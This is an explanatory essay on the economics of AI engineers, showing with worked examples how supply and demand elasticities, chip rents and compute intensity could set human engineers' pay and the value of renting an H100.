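# How a large supply of AI engineers would affect engineers' pay and the value of computing power

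## How the pay of engineers and the price of compute are set

Until recently, a company that wanted more software engineering done had to hire more engineers. AI systems now do part of that work. If they come to do all of it, the supply of engineers will depend more on computer chips than on universities and visas, because an AI engineer (an AI system that does an engineer's work) can work only while chips are running it.

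If chips can run millions of AI engineers, each chip might earn an engineer's salary, since it does an engineer's job. For a well-paid engineer, that is over $250,000 a year. Engineering might instead become cheap, leaving the chip earning little more than it does today. The outcome depends on how markets set the hourly price of engineers and chips, and much the same reasoning applies to both.

### What one more engineer is worth

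A hypothetical small software firm connects online shops to accounting programs and charges $40,000 for each connection. One engineer completes seven connections a year. A second engineer adds six, a third adds five, and so on. Economists call the output added by one more engineer, with the firm's other inputs unchanged, the marginal product of an engineer. The value of the marginal product is that added output multiplied by the price of a connection.

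| Engineer | Extra connections a year | Value at $40,000 each | Value at $60,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7 | $280,000 | $420,000 |
| 2nd | 6 | $240,000 | $360,000 |
| 3rd | 5 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 4th | 4 | $160,000 | $240,000 |
| 5th | 3 | $120,000 | $180,000 |

If an engineer costs $160,000 a year in pay and benefits, the firm hires four, because a fifth would bring in only $120,000. A profit-seeking firm will never pay a worker more than the value of the worker's marginal product, a principle that the OpenStax textbook chapter *The Theory of Labor Markets* presents as the first rule of labour markets.

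Competition keeps pay from settling far below the value the last engineer hired adds. If the firm paid its fourth engineer only $130,000, a rival in the same position could offer $140,000 and still come out $20,000 ahead, and bidding would continue until pay was close to $160,000. This is a tendency, and often a slow one, because people do not change jobs over every small raise and employers rarely know what a single engineer adds. All four engineers earn the same $160,000, even though the first one brought in $280,000, because they are interchangeable and the firm can always threaten to do without one of them. The firm takes in $880,000 and pays its engineers $640,000, which leaves $240,000 for computers, other costs and profit.

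Each engineer adds less than the one before because the first has the test servers, the product manager and the easiest customers to themselves, while the fifth has to share them. OpenStax attributes the decline to fixed capital, meaning equipment that does not grow with the workforce. If the firm went from four engineers to eight and also doubled its servers, managers and customers, the eight could complete 44 connections, and the eighth would be worth what the fourth is worth now. Marginal product falls when one input grows alone. This matters a good deal for AI engineers, because their number could grow much faster than the number of managers or customers.

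The price of software can fall too. In the table, the firm can sell any number of connections at $40,000, a reasonable assumption for a small firm in a large market. Suppose instead that a firm has to cut its price to $38,000 to sell 22 connections rather than 18. Its revenue rises from $720,000 to $836,000, so the fourth engineer is worth $116,000 to it, not $160,000. Even when no single firm has to cut its price to sell more, the price falls if every firm adds engineers at once.

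### Moving along the demand curve, and shifting it

The column of values at $40,000 is also the firm's demand curve for engineers, because it shows how many the firm will hire at each level of pay. If pay drops to $120,000, the firm hires a fifth engineer. Economists call this a movement along the demand curve.

If shops want more connections and the price rises to $60,000, each engineer is worth 50% more, and the last column applies instead of the one beside it. At the old pay of $160,000, the firm would hire five engineers. If there are no more engineers to hire, firms competing for the existing ones push pay up towards $240,000. This is a shift of the whole demand curve, not a movement along it. OpenStax's *Shifts in Demand and Supply for Goods and Services* illustrates the same distinction, which holds for any good, with the car market. Buyers take 18 million cars at $20,000 and 17 million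 at $22,000, which is a movement along the curve. When their incomes rise, they take 20 million at $20,000, which is a shift.

Adding engineers without any other change moves the market along the demand curve, which lowers the value of the last engineer hired. Pay would therefore hold up as millions of AI engineers arrive only if the demand curve also shifted, through new products, new firms, or more of the other things engineers work with. The disagreement over pay is mostly about how large that shift would be and how soon it would come.

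Demand for software creates demand for engineers, including AI engineers, which in turn creates demand for the chips that run them. Shifts in demand reach the chip market quickly. *The Great GPU Shortage*, an analysis by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a shift in demand for tokens (the fragments of text that AI models read and write) as a main reason chip rents rose in early 2026.

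### Two elasticities

The elasticity of demand, written η, is the percentage rise in the amount of engineering work bought when its price falls by one percent. Suppose firms buy 1,000 hours of engineering at $100 an hour, and the price drops to $90. If they now buy 1,200 hours, η is about 2, and their total spending rises from $100,000 to $108,000. If they buy only 1,050 hours, η is about 0.5, and spending falls to $94,500. η also determines how far the price must fall for firms to buy more work. One percent more hours lowers the price by half a percent when η is 2, and by two percent when η is 0.5. A higher elasticity therefore makes the fall in the hourly price smaller but doesn't prevent it. When η is above 1, engineers as a group earn more in total despite the lower price.

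The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a firm uses when their relative price changes by one percent. For example, a firm might buy 100 hours each of human and AI engineering at the same price before the AI hours become ten percent cheaper. If σ is 3, the firm moves to roughly 130 AI hours for every 100 human hours, and the human share of its spending shrinks. If σ is 0.5, it moves only to about 105 AI hours for every 100 human hours, and the human share grows. Inputs are substitutes in this sense when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

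The two elasticities have opposite effects on human hours when AI gets cheaper. In the same firm, AI accounts for half the cost of engineering, so a ten percent cut in its price makes engineering about five percent cheaper overall. If η is 2 and the firm passes the saving on, customers want ten percent more work. With σ at 3, so much of that work goes to AI that human hours still fall, from 100 to about 95. With σ at 0.5, they rise to about 107. If human pay doesn't change, cheaper AI engineering creates work for human engineers when η is larger than σ and reduces it when η is smaller.

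### Renting a chip by the hour

AI models run on specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs). The usual standard for comparing them is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts other chips into H100 equivalents in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. An H100-hour is the use of one H100 for one hour, and its rent is the price of that hour.

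The rent for an AI chip reflects what an hour of computing is worth now, while the purchase price reflects what buyers expect the chip to earn over several years. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A firm that rents one around the clock at, say, $3 an hour pays $26,280 a year and can stop when the agreement ends. A firm that buys one for $40,000 also pays for power and a building. If running the chip costs $1 an hour and tenants rent it for 8,000 hours a year at $3 an hour, the owner clears $16,000 a year and recovers the purchase price in two and a half years. By then, a better chip may have lowered the rent.

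Rents also differ by the length of the commitment. Cloud companies use "spot" for spare capacity that they can take back. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells it at up to 90 percent below the on-demand price and gives two minutes' notice of interruption, according to its guide *Best practices for Amazon EC2 Spot*. On-demand customers pay a posted hourly price and make no long commitment. People in the industry often call both the spot market. Most rental goes through privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, and AI companies commonly lock in large blocks of chips for four or five years, as SemiAnalysis reports.

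Quoted prices for renting GPUs can be misleading. Providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises, data centres fill up first. In early 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU, and a posted price is a poor guide to the value of another hour when no one can buy it. Prices in old contracts are also misleading, because a company that signed for three years before rents rose keeps paying the old rate however much its chips now earn. SemiAnalysis regards one-year contracts as the most sensitive sign of a tightening market.

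### Three ways to have more engineers

The supply of engineering work can grow because more people train as engineers or immigrate, because tools let each engineer do more, or because AI systems do the work alone. Evidence about one of these causes may not apply to the others.

The number of human engineers depends heavily on the definition. In the United States there were 1,717,800 software developers in 2025, or 1,905,400 with quality assurance analysts and testers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The median developer earned $135,980 a year. World totals are much less certain. The market research firm SlashData counted 36.5 million professionals among the total in *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025), up from 21.8 million three years earlier. Its *Global Developer Population* raised the total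 to 48.4 million for the third quarter of 2025. The programming-tool maker JetBrains estimated about 20.8 million professionals for the same year in its *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground*. SlashData includes anyone who takes part in a software project in any capacity, which probably explains much of the gap. The JetBrains figure looks safer for paid engineers in the narrower sense.

A tool raises its user's marginal product, but not necessarily their pay. Suppose an AI assistant doubles the output of the fourth engineer in the firm above, from four connections a year to eight. If every competitor has the same assistant and the price of a connection falls from $40,000 to $15,000, the engineer's annual output is worth $120,000 instead of $160,000. The engineer gains only if the price stays above $20,000.

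AI engineers that work alone need no human time, so their number can grow with the number of chips. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* points out that the stock of AI chips can double in a year, unlike the human population. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips manufacturers ship through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million AI agents at once on leading models. Even the low end is above the JetBrains count of the world's professional developers, though not all of those agents would be engineers. Li and Bye (2026) note in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that slow data-centre construction could delay the hardware.

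Current AI agents are somewhere between a tool and a worker who needs no help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents for every day of human work. Running time is a poor measure of how much the agents got done. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed a human to step in at least once. When Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee. Agents that need this much help still make a human engineer's time more valuable, at least on longer tasks, whereas agents that needed no help would compete with engineers.

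### What "return to compute" can mean

Strictly, the return to compute is the value of the extra output from one more chip-hour. It is the equivalent, for chips, of the value of an engineer's marginal product, and in a competitive rental market it equals the hourly rent. People also use the phrase to mean the total income from all chips or the profit from buying one, and one of these measures can rise while another falls.

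The rent for a chip can fall while total rental income and the first-year return on a new chip, as a share of its price, both rise. Suppose a million chips rent for $3 an hour each and, as in the earlier example, each costs $40,000 to buy and $1 an hour to run. If the number of chips then doubles and the rent falls to $2, total rental income rises from $3 million to $4 million an hour. If the price of a new chip has meanwhile dropped to $16,000, a buyer who rents it out for 8,000 hours in the first year makes $8,000 after running costs. That is 50 percent of the purchase price, compared with 40 percent for the earlier buyer.

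In early 2026, rents for computing power were rising, but the makers of AI servers raised their prices by far more than their component costs rose. Buying new servers became less profitable, so some operators postponed or abandoned their plans, which tightened the rental market further, according to SemiAnalysis. Operators with installed chips and contracts about to expire could charge the higher rents without paying the higher server prices.

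## From an engineer's salary to the rent of a chip, and back

In July 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that an H100 able to host a human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, because that is what such an engineer costs. That was 15 times the spot price at the time. Two months earlier, Siqi Zhu, a researcher at the University of Illinois, had used nearly the same reasoning to conclude that pay for work AI can do may be capped at a few dollars an hour. Both arguments assume that a firm choosing between equally good human and AI work won't pay more for one than for the other.

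### From pay to rent

A year has 8,760 hours, so $250,000 a year comes to about $28.50 an hour. If that is 15 times the spot price, Patel had a spot price of about $1.90 in mind. Market rents were higher by the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 for mid-October, in addition to the transaction rate in its title. Patel's hourly figure is about ten times that transaction rate. It also assumes a well-paid engineer. The median American developer earns $135,980 a year, or $15.50 an hour by the same calculation.

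A hidden assumption in the calculation is that one chip running all year does one engineer-year of work. A full-time engineer works about 2,000 hours a year. A chip that ran an AI engineer at human speed day and night would do more than four engineer-years, worth about $1.1 million at $125 an hour. Li and Bye account for these longer hours. They estimate that top-tier agents running nonstop on the hardware built through 2027 could supply as many weekly hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, or more than four employees per agent. Patel's $250,000 is right only if the AI engineer works at less than a quarter of human speed or needs more than four chips.

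The idea of one chip per engineer probably comes from a comparison with the brain. Patel noted in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, his earlier interview with SemiAnalysis's chief executive Dylan Patel, that an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is also one estimate for the human brain. He admitted that such estimates are rough and that the brain may have vastly more memory than the chip's 80 gigabytes. If the speeds did match, the chip would do as much work per hour as an engineer, and $250,000 would be too low by a factor of more than four. The difference in memory suggests a lower value per chip, since a model too large for one chip has to be spread over several.

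### From rent to pay

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, argues against the view that AI workers will drive pay to zero because copying software costs almost nothing. A copy does no work until a chip runs it. Zhu therefore treats AI agents as a technology that turns computing into labour, and derives a limit on human pay that he calls the compute-anchored wage:

w ≤ λ · k · r

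Here w is the hourly wage, r is the hourly rent of a chip, and k is the compute intensity, the number of H100-hours an AI system needs to do one hour of work. The term λ is the productivity of a human relative to the AI. If λ is 2, an hour of human work is worth two hours of AI work. So λ · k · r is the cost of the computing that would replace one hour of human work.

If λ is 2, k is 1 and a chip rents for $2 an hour, replacing an hour of human work costs $4. Zhu compares the wage with that cost in the proof.

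- If the wage is $3, firms hire only people. The wage is below the ceiling, and the ceiling has no effect.
- If the wage is $10, firms give all the work to AI. Nobody can keep a job doing this work at $10, so anyone who still does it must be earning $4 or less.
- If firms use both people and AI, neither can be cheaper than the other, so the wage is exactly $4.

Zhu fills in the formula with prices from 2024 and 2025. He uses a rent of $2, with $5 as a high case, and a k of 1 for a leading model and 0.05 for a small model trained for a narrow task. The resulting ceilings, in dollars an hour, are very low.

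| Human productivity relative to AI (λ) | Small model, k = 0.05, r = $2 | Leading model, k = 1, r = $2 | Leading model, k = 1, r = $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.05 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| 1 | $0.10 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $0.20 | $4.00 | $10.00 |

These ceilings apply to tasks on which people and AI are interchangeable, and such tasks seldom make up a whole job. The ceilings also cover only the part of pay that reflects output. An employer may pay extra for someone who can take legal responsibility or who has clients' trust.

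### One equation with two unknowns

When people and AI both do the same work, Zhu's limit becomes an equation, w = λ · k · r. Zhu takes the rent r as given and solves for the wage w. Patel's calculation uses the same equation to find the rent from a given wage.

Their numbers can be reconciled. Patel's engineer earns $125 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, and his chip takes all 8,760 hours of the year to do the same work. With λ at 1, k is therefore 4.38, and dividing $125 by k gives his rent of $28.50 an hour. If the rent stays at Zhu's $2, the same k gives a wage of $8.76 an hour, or $17,520 a year, which is also a year's rent for the chip. On Patel's assumption, a year of chip time and a year of an engineer's work must cost the same, but the equation doesn't determine whether both cost $250,000 or $17,520.

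Patel's wage of $125 is about 62 times Zhu's $2. Their different values of k account for a factor of 4.4, and the remaining factor of 14 comes from holding different prices fixed. The next table uses the October rent of $2.74 and keeps λ at 1.

| H100-hours per hour of work (k) | Rent if engineers still earn $125 an hour | Pay if chips still rent for $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $250.00 | $1.37 |
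| 1 | $125.00 | $2.74 |
| 2 | $62.50 | $5.48 |
| 4.38 | $28.54 | $12.00 |

More efficient software lowers k. Halving k doubles the rent in Patel's version and halves the wage in Zhu's. Zhu points out that if k kept falling while the rent stayed constant, the ceiling on pay would approach zero. By the same logic, if pay stayed constant, the rent would rise without limit. Neither price is likely to stay constant while k falls that far, so each calculation is best read as an extreme case.

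### How much computing an hour of work takes

Zhu puts k for a leading model between 0.5 and 2 but gives no measurements to support that range. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimated k from tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. About $80 of AI use at list prices did the equivalent of 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 for each hour of human work. That was half of what AWS charged for an H100-hour, which gives a k of about 0.5.

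This estimate depends heavily on AWS's price. At $2.74 an hour, $6 would rent an H100 for more than two hours. But the $6 includes the AI company's profit margin, so the chips cost less. The estimate also covers only tasks that the models could already solve. Even so, it suggests that Patel's implied k of 4.4 is high for such tasks, and a lower k would make his chip worth more than $250,000 a year if engineers' pay stayed the same.

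Counting tokens is less reliable. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, so it equates an eight-hour working day with about 240,000 tokens. In one set of tests that caseymilkweed cites, AI agents doing research engineering wrote about 499,000 tokens in an eight-hour run and read another 29 million. The agents wrote about twice as many tokens as Epoch AI assumes for a person, and used more than a hundred times as many if the tokens they read are included.

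The type of chip matters too. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reports an Nvidia test on the DeepSeek V4 Pro model in which an H200, a close relative of the H100, could run 1.4 agents at once and the newer GB300 could run 57.5. If each agent did an hour of engineering per hour, k would be about 0.7 on the H200 and 0.02 on the GB300. The owner of an H200 could charge only about a fortieth of a GB300's rent for this work. An old chip can therefore rent for as much as an engineer's salary only while there are too few new chips to do the work.

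### Which price moves

Which of the two readings is right depends on whether chips or engineering work is scarce at the margin. Chip owners rent to the highest bidder, so the rent depends on the least valuable use that still gets a chip. If AI engineering is worth $28.50 per chip-hour, engineering firms can outbid a company that makes $3 per chip-hour generating videos and take over its chips. The rent reaches $28.50 only if engineering and other equally valuable work use up all the chips and firms still want more.

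Suppose instead that firms have bought all the engineering they want at $125 an hour and some chips are left over. The spare chips go to less valuable work, and the rent settles at what firms will pay to use a chip for that work. Firms can then get AI engineering for much less than $125 an hour, and human engineers have to accept less to compete with it.

The number of chips relative to engineers gives some idea of which case is closer. According to an Epoch AI estimate that caseymilkweed cites, Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about 4 million H100s. On Patel's assumption, they could have done the work of 4 million engineers, about a fifth of the 20.8 million professional developers that JetBrains counted in 2025. Chips would have been scarce, and each might have rented for close to an engineer's pay. But even the low end of Li and Bye's range for chips built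 through 2027 is equivalent to 140 million full-time workers, nearly seven times the number of developers. Many of those chips will do other things, and an hour of an agent's time isn't yet equivalent to an hour of an engineer's work. Still, with that many chips, rents would reach Patel's level only if firms wanted far more engineering at today's pay. Li and Bye call demand the key uncertainty.

Between these cases, both prices fall. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) includes a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for labour:

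Y = K<sup>α</sup> (H + φa)<sup>1−α</sup>

Output Y comes from ordinary capital K, such as buildings and machines, together with human labour H and AI capital a. Each unit of AI capital replaces φ units of labour. If the unit is a chip-hour, φ equals 1/(λ · k). The wage equals the value of the output added by one more unit of labour, and the rent on a unit of AI capital is φ times the wage. Adding AI capital lowers the wage and the rent by the same percentage. With α at one third, for instance, doubling total labour, human and artificial, while K stays the same would cut both by about 21 percent. Patel's $125 wage would fall to $99 and his $28.50 rent to about $22.60. How far they fall in practice depends on how much more engineering work firms buy as it gets cheaper.

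This points to a weakness in Zhu's numbers, though his proof holds at any rent. He describes the supply of compute as limited and slow to respond in the short run. If so, firms rushing to replace engineers at $125 an hour with AI at $2 an hour would drive up the rent, and the ceiling on pay would rise with it. The ceiling would stay at $2 only if there were enough chips to do all that extra work at a rent of $2. Zhu also notes that the supply of human labour drops out of his equation, but it still matters indirectly, because the scarcity of engineers affects how much firms will bid for chips.

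Dylan Patel describes the same choice from the chip market's side. He argues that because new chips are scarce, the rent of an H100 depends on what customers can do with it, which has grown as AI models have improved. If manufacturers could make unlimited numbers of the newest chips, he says, an old one would be worth only what it costs to get the same computing from a new one. An H100 that cost $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and rented for $2 in 2024, would then rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Prices so far support his argument. SemiAnalysis reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Even the higher rent is far below an engineer's pay.

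### Why engineers earn more than the ceiling

The median American developer earns about $65 an hour. If a chip rents for $2.74 an hour and λ is 1, Zhu's ceiling is $2.74 an hour with k at 1, and $12 with Patel's k. Both are far below $65, so the equation doesn't hold for engineers as a whole. With k at 1, it would hold only if one hour of an engineer's time were worth about 24 hours of an AI's.

AI companies' profit margins explain only part of the gap. Most firms buy AI by the token and pay more than the rent of the chips, but even at those prices AI is much cheaper than a person on tasks it can finish. METR compared the list-price cost of its AI runs with the pay of a Google engineer on $143.61 an hour, as caseymilkweed notes. More than 80 percent of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the engineer would have cost.

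The rest has two main explanations. AI may still be able to do only some of an engineer's tasks, or it may already be good enough to replace engineers while firms, contracts and salaries are slow to adjust.

Zhu has a second version of his equation for incomplete substitution. It uses the elasticity of substitution, σ:

w / (k · r) = (α/β) · (H/A)<sup>−1/σ</sup>

The left side is the human wage divided by the cost of an hour of AI work. H and A are the hours of human and AI work that firms use, and α and β are weights for how much each contributes (this α is unrelated to the one in the earlier model). When σ is very large, the ratio of hours stops mattering and the equation reduces to the ceiling, with α/β in place of λ. When σ is small, human pay can be far above the cost of AI, because more AI hours make each human hour more valuable relative to an AI hour.

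For example, suppose the weights are equal and an hour of AI work costs $2.74. A human wage of $65 an hour is then about 24 times the cost of AI. With σ at 1, the wage reaches that level when firms use about 24 AI hours for every human hour. With σ at 0.5, it takes about five AI hours, and with σ at 2, more than 500.

Cheaper AI therefore lowers human pay directly, but also raises it by leading firms to use more AI hours for each human hour. Suppose the cost of an AI hour falls by 10 percent and firms respond by using 15 percent more AI hours per human hour. The lower cost by itself would cut human pay by 10 percent. If σ is 3, the extra AI hours raise pay by about 5 percent, so it ends up about 6 percent lower. If σ is 1, they raise it by about 15 percent, so it ends up about 3.5 percent higher.

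The answer may also differ between kinds of engineer. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI can replace routine coders but not the software architects and machine learning engineers who build it. As long as coders and AI do the same work, a coder's pay equals the price of the AI, so it falls as AI gets more productive, while the builders' pay rises. The ratio of builders' pay to coders' pay depends on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group. If the builders account for half the cost of producing AI, doubling its productivity quadruples the ratio.

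In their model, people produce AI without any chips, so a shortage of compute can't hold up its price or the coders' pay. The model therefore leaves out the situation Patel has in mind. But market power can have a similar effect. Jackson and Kanik find that a company with a monopoly on AI would charge more for it, and coders' pay would fall by less. The price firms pay for AI is what limits coders' pay, and that price can be well above the cost of the chips.

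### Telling the explanations apart

Rapid growth in AI use shows that firms are still adjusting, but not what they are adjusting towards. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000, at the prices outside customers pay (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Over 250 working days a year, $600 a day comes to $150,000. A company might spend that much on a replacement for its researchers, or on a tool that makes them more valuable.

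A better test would be how human hours on the same kind of work change as AI gets cheaper. If firms that double their use of AI cut those hours sharply, σ is high and the gap between pay and the ceiling should close as other firms follow. If they keep people on the work at high pay even after their use of AI has levelled off, the substitution is incomplete. AI companies are a good place to look because they have the best access to the technology and the fewest obstacles to using it. Data on pay and hours from a single point in time isn't enough, because a low σ and a high weight on human work can produce the same numbers.

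Freelance rates should react sooner than salaries, because freelancers and clients agree on a new price for each job. If AI can fully replace people on a well-specified coding task, freelance rates for that task should drop towards the ceiling within months and then follow chip rents. A 40 percent rise in rents would raise the ceiling by 40 percent, but would have little direct effect on the pay of engineers whom AI can't replace.

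For whole engineering jobs, the evidence so far favours incomplete substitution. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short in Epoch AI's November test, and OpenAI's agents often needed help with longer tasks. Slow adjustment can't explain those results, because in both cases someone had already given the AI the work. Slow adjustment is a better explanation for the narrower tasks that AI completes on its own at less than a tenth of the cost. Firms have a strong reason to switch to AI for those tasks, and pay for them is most likely to approach Zhu's ceiling.

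## What one more engineer is worth when there are many more

In *why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh Patel raises the main objection to his own $250,000 figure for a chip. If chips add ten million software engineers, one more engineer should be worth less, and so should the chip that runs it. He doubts this because the same argument about people would be the lump of labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming there is a fixed amount of work to do. He adds that economists generally don't expect skilled immigration to lower pay in the long run, though he allows that AI engineers might arrive too quickly and in numbers too large for that to hold.

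A fixed amount of work would mean an elasticity of demand, η, of zero, but the objection doesn't require that. Even if firms have plenty of work left for new engineers, those engineers will be worth less if that work is less valuable than what firms pay for today, and the important question is how much less.

### Ten million more, or ten times as many

A simple demand curve gives an answer for any elasticity:

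v = v<sub>0</sub> · (L/L<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−1/η</sup>

L<sub>0</sub> is the number of engineering hours firms use now, and v<sub>0</sub> is the value of the last of those hours. L and v are the same quantities after AI engineers arrive. If an hour of work still takes the same amount of computing, the rent that engineering can support falls by the same percentage as v. The table applies the formula to Patel's rent of $28.50 an hour, first for ten times the current supply of engineers and then for ten million engineers added to the 20.8 million professional developers in the JetBrains count.

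| Elasticity of demand (η) | Value left after a tenfold rise | Rent after a tenfold rise | Rent after adding ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | $0.29 | $13.00 |
| 1 | 10% | $2.85 | $19.25 |
| 2 | 32% | $9.01 | $23.42 |
| 4 | 56% | $16.03 | $25.84 |

Patel's figure of ten million AI engineers would raise the world's supply of engineers by only 48 percent, and with η at 2 the chip would still earn about $205,000 a year. A tenfold supply would take 187 million AI engineers, which is within the 140 to 700 million full-time equivalents that Li and Bye expect from the hardware built through 2027. If all of those did engineering, then with η at 2, the chip would rent for about $10 an hour at the low end of their range and $5 an hour at the high end.

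The $0.29 in the first row is what engineering firms would pay, and no chip owner would accept it while other customers pay $2.74, the transaction rate in October 2026. Owners would rent their chips out for other work, so the number of AI engineers would stop growing well before the rent fell to $0.29. Engineering firms would no longer pay more than $2.74 once supply had grown about threefold if η is 0.5, tenfold if η is 1, and 108-fold if η is 2. A commenter on Patel's essay guessed that $250,000 might be only the first rate at which chips replace people, and that it could fall to $50,000 once coding agents take over. That fall would require five times the present supply if η is 1 and 25 times if η is 2.

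### More chips, or better use of them

The supply of AI engineers can grow because there are more chips or because each hour of work needs less computing. These two causes affect the rent differently, and the difference is easiest to see when AI does nearly all the work.

Let K be the number of chips and k, as before, the H100-hours needed for one hour of engineering. The chips then supply L = K/k hours of engineering every hour. If an AI hour is as good as a human one, a chip-hour earns the value of an engineer-hour divided by k. Putting L into the demand curve and dividing by k gives

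r ∝ (K/k)<sup>−1/η</sup> / k = K<sup>−1/η</sup> · k<sup>1/η − 1</sup>

The exponent on K is negative for any η, so more chips always lower the rent. The exponent on k changes sign when η is 1, so better efficiency raises the rent only if η is above 1. When k halves, each chip does twice as much work, but the extra work lowers the price of every hour. With η at 2, the price falls by 29 percent, and selling twice the hours at 71 percent of the old price brings in 41 percent more per chip. With η at 0.5, the price falls by 75 percent and revenue per chip halves.

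| η | Rent: twice the chips | Rent: half the computing per hour of work | Rent: both | Value of an engineer-hour: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −75% | −50% | −88% | −94% |
| 1 | −50% | 0% | −50% | −75% |
| 2 | −29% | +41% | 0% | −50% |
| 4 | −16% | +68% | +41% | −29% |

The last two columns matter most for the disagreement over pay. When η is 2, doubling both the number of chips and the efficiency leaves the rent unchanged but halves the value of an hour of engineering. Chip owners can therefore earn as much as before, or more, from changes that cut the pay of every human who does the same work as the AI. Better efficiency does not raise those engineers' pay at any value of η.

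Bitcoin mining is close to η = 1. As another commenter on Patel's essay pointed out, the network pays miners a fixed reward plus fees, so adding machines doesn't increase the total that miners share. If every machine became twice as fast, no miner would earn more.

### When demand grows too

So far the demand curve has stayed in place. To let it move, call D the amount of engineering that firms would buy at an unchanged price, with D equal to 1 today. The rent becomes

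r ∝ (D/K)<sup>1/η</sup> · k<sup>1/η − 1</sup>

If k doesn't change, the rent stays at today's level only when demand D grows as fast as the number of chips, whatever the elasticity η. When demand grows more slowly than that, the rent falls less if η is high. For example, if chips grow tenfold and D only fivefold, the rent drops by 29 percent with η at 2 and by 75 percent with η at 0.5. A fall in k can also support the rent when η is above 1, but it lowers engineers' pay. To keep both the rent and pay at today's level, D would have to grow as fast as K/k, the total amount of work the chips can do.

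Patel's chip can keep earning $250,000 a year as chips multiply only if firms keep finding new work as valuable as the work they already pay for. Immigrants create some of that work by spending what they earn. AI engineers don't spend, as readers of Patel's essay noted, and whoever collects the income from their work may not spend it on software.

Demand for AI has shifted. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy tokens from hundreds of AI models. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly volume rose from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion a year later. Agents' share of tokens rose from 19 to 79 percent over the same period. An agent may call a model many times for one task and reread its own work dozens or hundreds of times. Developers bought many of those tokens because the models could do new things, and would have wanted more of them even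 if prices had stayed the same.

Patel's central claim, that better models earn more from the same chips, is about this kind of shift. But demand for compute can grow even when demand for engineering doesn't, because agents take over work that people used to do. That growth ends once AI does nearly all engineering. From then on, demand for the chips that do this work can grow only as fast as demand for engineering itself.

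### What the Jevons paradox predicts

People who expect cheap AI to be good for engineers often appeal to the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain was burning more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Efficiency made steam power cheaper, and the many new uses people found for it consumed more coal than the better engines saved.

AI engineers use compute as steam engines used coal. If the rent on chips stays constant, halving k halves the cost of an hour of AI engineering. If η is 2, firms buy four times as many hours, each needing half the computing, so they use twice as many chip-hours. If η is 0.5, they buy only 41 percent more hours and use 29 percent fewer chip-hours. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) state in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the paradox occurs whenever the elasticity of demand is above 1.

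This is the same threshold as in the rent formula, because in both cases total spending on engineering has to rise. The extra money buys more chips if they are plentiful and raises their rent if their number is fixed.

The paradox doesn't predict a higher price for an hour of engineering. With η at 2, ten times the supply raises total spending on engineering by a factor of 3.2 but lowers the price of an hour from $125 to about $40. An engineer paid by the hour or by the year gets the lower price.

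The paradox does not always hold. Epoch AI notes that most studies of modern energy use find the opposite, with efficiency reducing total consumption. Better fuel economy in cars mainly saves money, whereas more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it. As computing got cheaper, American spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000. That share then fell even though computing kept getting cheaper, possibly because most people who wanted a computer had one.

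Epoch AI still expects spending on AI compute to rise steeply if AI can replace workers in general. Labour receives about 60 percent of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6 percent, so compute spending could grow a hundredfold before it matched what employers now spend on people. For a given total, the more chips there are, the less the owner of each one would receive.

### Engineers are one part of a product

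Firms want engineers because customers want software. Economists call this derived demand. It depends on how strongly customers respond to the price of the product, on how large a part of the cost engineering is, and on how easily engineering can replace the firm's other inputs. If the prices of those other inputs stay the same, the relationship is

η = s · η<sub>p</sub> + (1 − s) · σ

Here s is engineering's share of the cost, η<sub>p</sub> is the elasticity of demand for the finished product, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between engineering and everything else, such as product managers, sales staff and customer support.

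The small firm that connects shops to accounting programs spends about 73 percent of its revenue on engineers. Suppose its customers respond strongly to price, with η<sub>p</sub> at 2, and engineers are poor substitutes for sales staff, with σ at 0.2. Then η is about 1.5. At a firm with the same customers but only 30 percent of its costs in engineering, η is about 0.74, so demand for engineering can be inelastic even when demand for software is elastic.

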